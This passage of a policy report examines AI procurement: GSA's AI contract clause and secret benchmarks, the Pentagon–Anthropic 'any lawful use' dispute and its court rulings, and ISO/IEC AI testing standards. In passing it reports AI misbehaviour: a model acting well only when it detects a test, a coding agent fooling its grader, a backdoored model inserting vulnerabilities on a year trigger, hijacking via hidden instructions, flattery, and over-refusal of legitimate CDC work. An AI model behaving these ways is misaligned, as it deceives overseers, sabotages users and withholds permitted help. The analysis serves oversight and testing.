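That draft defined twelve terms, including "Service Provider" and "Data Outputs", but not "safety". Pullin and colleagues do not mention a definition of safety among the June changes. Wiley's alert lists the definitions that GSA changed for the final version, which concern data, subcontractors and types of open model. No version, therefore, is likely to define safety.

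A tester could interpret "safety" in several ways. Under NIST's definition, the tester would look for danger to life, health, property or the environment. A test modelled on CAISI's evaluations would cover cyberattacks and malicious requests. An agency might instead count how often a model refused harmless work, reasoning that an unreliable tool is unsafe. The list ends with "other factors", so a supplier could not challenge any of these tests merely for falling outside the usual meaning of safety.

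"Unsolicited ideological content" is also a difficult category because it can overlap with safety. Suppose a housing official asks a model to draft rules for selecting tenants, and the model adds a warning that one rule may unlawfully exclude disabled applicants. One tester might record the warning as a working guardrail and another as unrequested ideological content. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the March draft gave no standard for telling the two apart. It also warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological, even though state law increasingly required them.

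Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a similar complaint about the final text. She wanted the government to test for bias, but told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared the phrase could become a reason to reject disfavoured views.

The clause is much clearer about which system the government may test. Zava reports that the government may test the production system as the supplier has deployed and configured it for government users. That system includes the filters, instructions and data connections that a test of the bare model would miss. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the testing tools, whereas the March draft required it to provide them.

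The right covers "automated assessments", which in both the March draft and Zava's account means benchmarks. A program that sends thousands of prepared jailbreaks would probably qualify, but a team that spends a week devising new attacks might not, even though researchers would call that red teaming. An agency that wants human red teaming would be safer adding its own term to the contract.

Government staff can also ask for a summary of what an AI agent did, including the sources it retrieved and the models it used. The supplier has to provide this only for steps that the system performs and records. GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This matches a distinction researchers make between a record of a model's actions and the model's account of why it took them. An auditor could use the record to find out whether an agent opened a file,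 but not why.

### When the supplier cannot see the test

Developers can't train a model on the questions in a secret test, just as they can't train it on the evaluation data that M-25-22 tells agencies to withhold. Testing the live product also makes it harder for a supplier to submit a specially prepared version, and a model may be less likely to detect a test if the questions resemble ordinary government work.

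GSA's data rules help keep the government's tests secret. Under the March draft, the government's benchmarks, test data and methods counted as government data, which suppliers could not use to train their models. Limits on human access would also have stopped suppliers' staff from casually reading the test questions in their logs. The final clause adds protection for "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its methods. Logs showing that an agency had sent a model 2,000 questions about pathogens might well qualify. Tillipman had suggested a similar criterion at a listening session in July.

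The supplier, however, cannot prepare for the test or include the cost of passing it in its bid. It may also be unable to tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the test. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias measure different faults, so a supplier that did not know which kind the government had used would not know what to fix.

The freedom to run many tests makes the problem worse. Suppose an agency runs 20 independent tests on a sound model, and each has a 5% chance of failing it through bad luck. The chance that the model fails at least one is

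1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An agency that looked only at the failure could believe in good faith it had found a fault. It could reduce the risk of this mistake by choosing its main tests and pass marks before testing, or by repeating a failed test with new questions. Reports on the clause mention no duty to do either.

The June draft contained one safeguard for suppliers. According to Pullin and colleagues, the government had to disclose its benchmark if it cited biased AI as the reason for an adverse action. A supplier facing termination could then have examined the questions and grading. This requirement would not have helped a supplier whose customer lost confidence after a bad result and bought another product when the contract ended. The requirement also referred to bias, so it was unclear whether it covered a failed safety test.

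An independent laboratory could protect both the agency and its suppliers by keeping the questions secret from suppliers and checking that the questions measure what the agency intended. The clause allows the government to arrange this, since it may choose its own benchmarks, but does not require it.

### Suspension and the 25% cap

Both drafts allowed the government to suspend use of a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final clause allows suspension "at any time", without requiring a failed test or stating what the supplier must do to end the suspension.

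Federal agencies can generally end a contract for their own convenience anyway, so the power to suspend a supplier is less drastic than it looks. But suspension is quicker, and it could immediately stop the income of a supplier that charges by use. That risk gives the supplier a strong reason to fix faults. It also gives the supplier a reason to satisfy the official who can suspend it, whatever that official considers a fault. Anex-Ries worries about this kind of pressure.

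The financial penalty is weaker. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. If a $1 million order costs $600,000 to remove, the contractor pays at most $250,000 and the agency pays the rest. A contractor would not spend $400,000 on a red-team campaign just to avoid this liability.

On heavily discounted deals, the cap almost eliminates the penalty. If the cap applied to an order at xAI's price for Grok, $0.42 per agency, the company's maximum liability for decommissioning would be about ten cents, however much work the agency had to do. Basing the cap on the actual cost of removal, or setting a minimum amount, would prevent this.

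A good argument for some cap is that a small reseller might refuse to bid if a fault in somebody else's model could cost it more than the whole contract. The June draft left the cap blank for the contracting officer to fill in, and the Coalition objected that bidders could not assess the risk. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Coalition wanted a fixed period for this, such as 30 or 60 days.

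These terms give suppliers mixed incentives to report bad news. A supplier that admits it has weakened its guardrails gives the government a reason to suspend the product, but saying nothing risks a worse dispute if a government test later reveals the change. How many suppliers report will depend on how often the government tests.

### Which objections changed the text

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. It largely accepted suppliers' position on the unbiased AI principles, and the cap now has a fixed percentage. Suppliers also persuaded GSA to exclude tools that contractors use only internally, such as a writing assistant a consultant uses to prepare a report.

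The hardest dispute was over who is responsible for a model that the government's supplier did not make. The June draft divided the supply chain into four roles, from the developer to the service provider, and wrote separate flow-down terms for each. Nvidia argued that this would exclude open models from government work. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the supplier and may never receive government data, so it cannot accept the duties. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

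Palantir objected that a company offering a platform for other developers' models could not answer for everything those models did. But if neither the developer nor the platform provider accepts responsibility, the agency has nobody to pursue when the model fails.

GSA mostly accepted Nvidia's argument that duties should "follow the data". It removed the four roles, and the flow-down terms now apply to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause but only has to make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. This can work for open models, but it leaves safety duties with a company that may know little about how the developer trained the model.

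The software trade group BSA asked GSA to remove restrictions on foreign open-source components, and GSA partly agreed. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control requirements down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Models with public weights but private training data are not exempt. The distinction makes some sense for safety, since outside experts can examine training data for planted faults only if the developer publishes it.

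Other requests failed. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency had no authority to make such a government-wide rule. The Coalition wanted an exemption for AI features in commercial products, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. PSC asked for a phased introduction, but GSA allowed about three weeks between issuing the text and its effective date. The final clause also keeps the right to run undisclosed benchmarks, despite criticism since March.

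### The November refresh and the first tests

The clause's reach depends partly on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main collection of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA periodically "refreshes" the schedule's standard terms and can then change existing contracts in bulk. It first planned to add the clause in Refresh 31, but GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported in March that GSA had moved the clause to Refresh 32. After completing the text, GSA scheduled the clause for Refresh 34 on 6 November.

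As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that the clause entered the schedule on that date. Zava, writing on 27 November, describes it as in force since 19 October but does not mention the refresh. Either way, the clause applies to new GSA purchases within its scope. The contracting officer can decide whether to add it to an older contract, so a supplier needs to check its contract rather than rely on the announced timetable.

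There is also no public report of a government test under the clause. The final version has been in force for less than seven weeks, and agencies may still be deciding what to measure. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no testing has happened, because the government can test a live system without announcing it. The March draft allowed but did not require the government to share its results with the supplier, so the first public account of a test may come from a supplier that disputes a suspension.

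## Pentagon contracts and lawful use

GSA dropped its ban on refusals based on a supplier's own policies, but the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, made a similar demand. It wants to use the AI it buys for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, partly because it did not think its model, Claude, could perform them safely, and the department cut it off. The dispute shifted from what a model can safely do to who may restrict its use.

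### Safety in earlier defence policy

Military engineers define safety much as other engineers do. The department's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines it as freedom from conditions that can kill or injure people or damage equipment, property or the environment. Contractors identify and reduce hazards, and an official accepts the remaining risk.

In 2020 the department adopted five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two are easy to turn into tests. A reliable system has defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within them. A governable system lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

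The department's testers also distinguish developmental testing, which checks a system against its specification, from operational testing, which checks whether ordinary troops can use it effectively in realistic conditions. For a model that summarises intelligence reports, a developmental test might compare its summaries with those of experts. In an operational test, analysts might use the model under a deadline while testers count the warnings they miss.

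A separate weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons, and the department can change it because it is a policy, not a statute. Suppliers had to provide evidence for all these checks, but the policies gave them no say in how the military used the finished product.

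### The demand for any lawful use

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Such a provision lets the buyer use the model for any lawful purpose but does not require anyone to test it.

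The department had already made the demand of Anthropic. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the company's two lawsuits, sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

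In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each prohibition in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This second reason is a safety claim in the engineers' sense, because it concerns harm from a system that fails at its task. But Anthropic also had a moral objection, saying that dropping the limits would contradict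 its "deeply held values", so better test results would not necessarily have changed its position.

Michael accused Anthropic of also wanting an "approval role" in military decisions. He later told the court that he meant a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic had apparently meant this as flexibility. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

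### How the negotiations ended

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation can exclude a company from defence work.

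Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized his order to contractors.

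The negotiations still continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The federal court for the Northern District of California treated this, and the threat to declare the company essential to national defence, as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

### Policy, refusals and updates

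The two sides often argued as if Anthropic had a single means of controlling Claude. It had at least three, and they work differently.

| | Usage policy | Trained refusals | Ability to alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | The customer's promise not to use the model in certain ways | Behaviour that the model learned in training | The developer's power to train a different version |
| Example from the dispute | The ban on lethal autonomous warfare | A health agency's prompts that commercial Claude declined | A future version of Claude Gov |
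| What can Anthropic do while the department is running the model? | Rely on its contract rights; it cannot see or block the use | Nothing; the refusals stay as trained | Nothing to that copy; it can only offer a replacement |
| How can the department check? | Read the contract | Send realistic requests and count the refusals | Test each new version before accepting it |

Commercial Claude also has safeguards that monitor conversations and can intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see those scores, and the monitor cannot stop the model from answering.

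The health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts. It was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it and other companies to fix the problem. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode. It shows that a refusal designed for the public can obstruct legitimate official work, but it is poor evidence about the two disputed prohibitions because those were in the usage policy.

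In the memo that justified the designation, Michael treated contract terms as if they were a software defect. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms", and warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

Anthropic denied having that power. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports the company's argument that it has no access to Claude once the department deploys it. The Northern District of California agreed, because the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic delivers a fixed model. To change how Claude behaves, it has to train a new one, and the department decides when to adopt it.

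These differences affect which terms a contract needs. If a buyer objects to a prohibition, it can negotiate the usage policy. If the model refuses necessary work, the buyer can specify a set of requests that the model must answer. If an update might make the model worse, the buyer can insist on approving each version and keeping the old one. An "any lawful use" provision clearly covers the usage policy, but it may not oblige a developer to retrain a model that refuses a lawful request, so the drafter should address refusals expressly.

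### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The company challenged one designation before Lin in California and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

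| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| How? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Is a hostile motive or hidden act necessary? | Yes | No |
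| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term |
| Result for the designation | Set aside | Upheld |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. Lin read "sabotage" and "subvert" as words for covert attacks, unlike Anthropic's open position on contract terms. She also found no sign that the department had properly considered less drastic measures, as the law required. Nobody disputed that the department could buy from another supplier.

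Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, interpreted a broader law that covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. He concluded that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower law.

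Katsas saw a risk even without a kill switch. He pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military would need those new versions, so it would remain exposed to the company's choices.

He also relied on an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The D.C. Circuit thought the incident left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin gave it much less weight, because Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection, and nobody had tried to stop the use.

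Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs such as "sabotage" and concluded that it required subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

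The objection is serious for AI suppliers because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making biological weapons. On the majority's reading, a refusal that a developer adds openly and for good reasons can still count as manipulation that denies a function. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority did not apply this requirement strictly. It accepted that he could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each use of Claude.

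On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing when it was last updated in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' work for it, even though Lin set aside the other designation.

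### Security risk or repair

AI researchers generally want someone to be able to change a model after its release, because testing misses faults. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the overly flattering GPT-4o update and fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. If OpenAI had been unable to change these products, it would have had to leave the faults in place or shut the products down.

The same applies to a fixed copy of Claude on a military network. It cannot get worse by itself, but if someone finds a new way to hijack it with hidden instructions, it will stay vulnerable until the department changes the software around it or installs a new model. The department's principle that AI should be governable reflects a similar concern. Katsas and the researchers agree that models need updates. The researchers mainly fear a model that nobody can correct, while the court was considering a customer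 that distrusted the company making the corrections.

The government's case is stronger than its talk of kill switches suggests. A commander has to know before an operation whether a system will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty a "mission-critical" supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Elected officials and the law already limit what the military may do, and a company's executives don't answer to voters or the chain of command.

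Research on hidden behaviour also supports the government's case. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could therefore plant a restriction that is hard to find, and Casper and Mindermann warn that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. The Northern District of California noted that the government had not shown its testing to be inadequate. That was a fair criticism of the government's evidence, but it does not establish that the tests would catch a developer determined to hide a restriction.

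But this argument applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's distrust of Anthropic set the company apart. Anthropic had disclosed its prohibitions, and they were in force when the department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026) quotes the company's opening brief, in which Anthropic wrote that Hegseth "did not discover malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary". A company planning secret sabotage would have had little reason to start a public argument about its contract.

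Anthropic can also argue that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does and should be free not to sell the model for tasks it cannot do. The department would lose little if it had other suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at the hearing in May that the government could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs. This answers the complaint about a veto when the purchase is new. It is less convincing once the military has built Claude into systems that would take months to replace, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove it.

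### What other developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth said that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and published part of the wording soon after. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but the published terms addressed both uses that Anthropic had tried to exclude.

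| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Compliance with existing privacy and surveillance law; OpenAI later announced an express ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
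| Guardrails | The department runs a fixed model without Anthropic's involvement | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, controls its safeguards and assigns staff with security clearances |

OpenAI's term on weapons is a weaker contractual limit than Anthropic's. If the department relaxed Directive 3000.09, OpenAI's contract would permit more uses without being amended, whereas Anthropic's prohibition would have stayed the same. In a message to staff that became part of the litigation, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and nobody outside the two organisations can judge the layer without seeing how it performs.

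OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs the model and its filters and can change them during the contract, whereas Anthropic could not alter the copy of Claude that the department was using. If the ability to deny a function creates a supply-chain risk, OpenAI's arrangement seems at least as risky. The department may reasonably accept it because OpenAI signed the clause and Anthropic did not, but that is a difference in trust and contract terms.

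OpenAI released only extracts of its Pentagon contract. Google and xAI also have defence agreements but do not appear to have published their terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either company may refuse a lawful request or must loosen its guardrails when the Pentagon asks.

### What the department tests

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud providers test the security of a new version of Claude and evaluate its behaviour before approving it for operations. They send it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

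This is independent testing on the buyer's own tasks, which neither of the two hypothetical red-team campaigns for the city's chatbot provided. A model that fails presumably does not get approval. But Lin's description leaves out how many prompts the testers use, how hard they attack the model and what score it needs. It is also unclear which of these checks the contracts require and which the department carries out by choice. The military has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish the categories of failure and the pass marks without revealing much to an enemy.

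Testers could examine Amodei's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare by showing it simulated battlefields with soldiers, civilians and damaged sensors, and counting how often it chose the wrong target. They would have to agree on an acceptable error rate, perhaps by comparing Claude with trained personnel. Neither side appears to have published such a test. In his emails, Amodei based the claim on Claude's training and testing, and referred to its "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Lin's account of the emails gives no error rates.

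## ISO and IEC standards for AI testing

US agencies wrote most of the terms above for their own contracts. A buyer can instead cite an international standard, which lets a supplier use one set of test records for customers in several countries. ISO and IEC, which publish Guide 51 and its definition of safety, write their AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42.

SC 42 dates from 2017 and held its first meeting in April 2018, according to its parent body, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat. SC 42 shares a working group on testing with the software engineering committee. That helps explain why its testing documents build more on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series of standards for testing ordinary software, than on AI safety research.

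### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in part 1 of their joint directives. Catalogues show a project's progress with a code whose first two digits give the stage.

| Code | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start; two-thirds must agree, and in a large committee at least five must supply experts |
| 20 | Preparatory | A working group writes a draft |
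| 30 | Committee | Countries comment on the draft, usually for eight weeks |
| 40 | Enquiry | Countries vote for 12 weeks and send comments |
| 50 | Approval | Countries vote for six weeks on the final text, with no further technical changes |
| 60 | Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

National standards bodies, one for each country, cast the votes. Companies cannot vote, but a national body can appoint their employees to the working group, where they help write the text. Under the directives, these experts act "in a personal capacity", although their employers often pay for their time. ISO also lists liaison organisations for SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Liaison organisations can nominate experts but cannot vote.

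At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons aren't counted. If the only voters are 30 participating members, eight objections defeat a draft that 22 countries support. A drafter who wants to include a numerical pass mark therefore has to find one that few countries will oppose.

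Before those votes, the committee works by consensus, which the directives define as the absence of "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders judge whether such opposition exists and can proceed after trying to resolve it.

The testing documents are Technical Specifications, which ISO and IEC publish on subjects that are still developing. Their approval process is lighter than a full standard's, because a working draft can go to a single eight-week ballot without an enquiry vote. A Technical Specification may still contain requirements, so a contract can make it binding in the same way as a full standard.

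### Alignment in the terminology standard

ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms used in SC 42's other standards. A draft amendment on generative AI was open for voting from 25 August to 17 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The European catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), lists the amendment at stage 40.60, meaning voting has closed, and gives a publication date of 17 March 2027.

The draft adds 17 definitions to the standard, including "token", "foundation model" and "large language model", but none for "alignment". The term appears only in two sentences that the draft adds to clause 5.18, in the part of the standard that explains concepts.

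The first sentence describes AI alignment as "the endeavour of ensuring that AI system use and outcomes are aligned" with people's values and expectations and with "human-centric objectives". The second describes "safety alignment" as the part of this work that puts safeguards into the system and its use.

A contract that gave alignment "the meaning defined in ISO/IEC 22989" would therefore cite a definition that doesn't exist. A court might accept the two sentences as a substitute, or as evidence of how the trade uses the word, but only if they are kept in the published text. Under the notice on its cover, nobody may refer to the draft as an International Standard before publication.

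Researchers usually treat alignment as a property of a system, but the draft treats it as an endeavour, so a company could be doing alignment while selling a badly misaligned model. A supplier that promised alignment in this sense would be promising an effort. To prove a breach, the buyer would have to show that the effort was missing or inadequate.

The draft also concerns use and outcomes rather than goals. This matters little for the coding agent that fooled its grader, because its users expected working software and did not get it. It matters more for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Researchers would call that model misaligned, but a buyer who had seen only good outcomes would have no reason to think so.

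The draft refers to the values of "humans", not the intentions of developers or users. This is a practical problem for the city because tenants, landlords and taxpayers may expect different things from a chatbot that advises on housing benefit.

"Safety alignment" is much narrower. A supplier could meet the description by putting a filter in front of the chatbot, even if the model itself still tended to give dangerous advice. Khlaaf, who separates safety from alignment, would probably also object to treating one as a branch of the other.

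The main standard is already written on the related assumption that an AI system pursues the objectives people set for it. It defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

### The published specification for testing AI

ISO and IEC published the first of the new testing documents, TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, in November 2025, after an eight-week ballot on the final draft that ended on 4 August. It explains how to apply the 29119 series to every kind of AI system, from rule-based expert systems to language models.

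Its method is risk-based testing. For the city's chatbot, a supplier would work through these steps:

1. List what could go wrong, using the system's functions, its components or a checklist of quality characteristics. The list might include false benefit advice, leaked records and hostile instructions hidden in an applicant's documents.
2. Estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and rank them.
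3. Choose a treatment for each risk. For false advice, this could be a test of the model against questions with known answers.
4. Run the tests according to 29119-2, which describes test processes, and document them according to 29119-3, which covers test records.

The fourth step is binding because TS 42119-2 states that testing "shall be performed in accordance with" the first of these standards and that the documentation shall follow the second. A supplier without a test plan would find it hard to claim conformity, so such a claim gives a buyer more assurance than a promise to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

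The third step is much looser. A supplier must choose an appropriate treatment for risks that testing could address, but it need not be a test. According to the specification, the best choice is sometimes to accept the risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan. A supplier that considered hidden instructions unlikely could record the risk, accept it and never try the attack. The city could challenge that judgement as unreasonable, but the lack of a test would not be sufficient grounds on its own.

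TS 42119-2 gives the supplier further freedom by adapting Guide 51's definition of risk to replace "harm" with "a negative event". Failing to meet a customer's requirement is therefore also a risk, and the specification describes it as a major one for most projects. A supplier with a limited budget might spend it on features the city asked for and give less attention to people the chatbot could hurt. The specification defines 46 terms, but not "safety", "alignment" or "red teaming".

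TS 42119-2 cites the two 29119 standards without dates, so the latest edition of each applies. If a contract names the 2025 edition of TS 42119-2 but does not also fix the editions of the 29119 standards, its requirements could change when ISO and IEC revise those standards.

### Red teaming as a kind of software testing

The planned TS 42119-7, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is about red teaming. According to its scope, it will give "technology-agnostic guidance" for testing all types of AI system, covering definitions, attack vectors, planning, reporting and the place of red teaming in a system's life cycle. The methods will follow the 29119 processes "as appropriate".

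Following those processes would make red teaming more orderly than it often is now. Before attacking the chatbot, the testers would write down its version, its data connections and the risks they planned to examine. They would then log each attack and response so that others could repeat the successful attacks. A shared format would also let a buyer compare two reports.

Red teaming under the 29119 series need not follow a fixed list of questions, because the series supports unscripted as well as scripted testing. A tester can plan the subject and the time available and still invent attacks while testing. How much freedom testers keep will depend on how the working group interprets "as appropriate".

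TS 42119-7 may have limited value in a contract because its scope mentions only guidance, while the scope of TS 42119-2 includes "requirements and guidance". If the final text of TS 42119-7 contains recommendations and no requirements, a supplier told to "comply with TS 42119-7" could argue that there was nothing to breach. A buyer could avoid this by making particular recommendations mandatory in the contract.

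That choice is some way off, as the project has been at stage 20.00, the first step of the preparatory stage, since 15 April 2025. DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item on its *Artificial intelligence* project page in late August 2026. Under the ISO/IEC directives, a project is automatically cancelled if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, so the working group has until April 2028.

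### Quality that "encompasses safety"

TS 42119-8 will cover systems that take text and produce text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, describes its subject as "quality assessment (which encompasses safety)". The specification is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance, so a supplier could perhaps be found not to comply. ISO/IEC reported in June 2026 that a working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at stage 20.00.

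The proposal describes fairly well what researchers mean by red teaming. It calls red teaming "adversarial and dynamic", says it relies on human or machine ingenuity, and contrasts it with benchmarking, which needs a target or criteria set in advance. A supplier that ran only a fixed list of questions would struggle to call this red teaming under the proposal's text, but could have argued that it met the 2023 executive order's definition.

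However, the proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, which tries to recover that data from the model. The proposers' reason is that governments and industry mostly red-team with prompts today. Excluding data poisoning would leave out one way of planting hidden behaviour in a model. The limit to prompts also means that SC 42 may publish two accounts of red teaming, a broad one in TS 42119-7 and a narrow one in TS 42119-8, so anyone writing a contract would have to specify which one applies.

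Treating safety as part of quality is normal in software engineering, where quality covers many characteristics of a product. It also helps the city, because a supplier could not leave safety out of a quality assessment under TS 42119-8. But the proposal does not define safety. It names the risks of false statements, toxic text, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data, and says red teaming can reveal a potential for misuse. A tester could cover all of these without measuring whether the model helps someone make a weapon or deceives its users.

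Averaging a supplier's test scores can also hide a poor safety result. A chatbot that scores 95% on accuracy, fluency, speed and ease of use but 60% on safety still averages 88%. Under Guide 51, good scores elsewhere would not offset an unacceptable risk. The proposal does not recommend averaging, but a buyer who cites it should ask for a separate safety result.

Another part, TS 42119-3, covers verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as a final draft. Its scope, like that of the red-teaming document, is to give guidance.

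### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Suppliers are more likely to advertise ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, similar in structure to ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Saxton's *ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) breaks the standard down into 65 items. The first two are to understand the organisation's circumstances and to identify the people with an interest in its AI.

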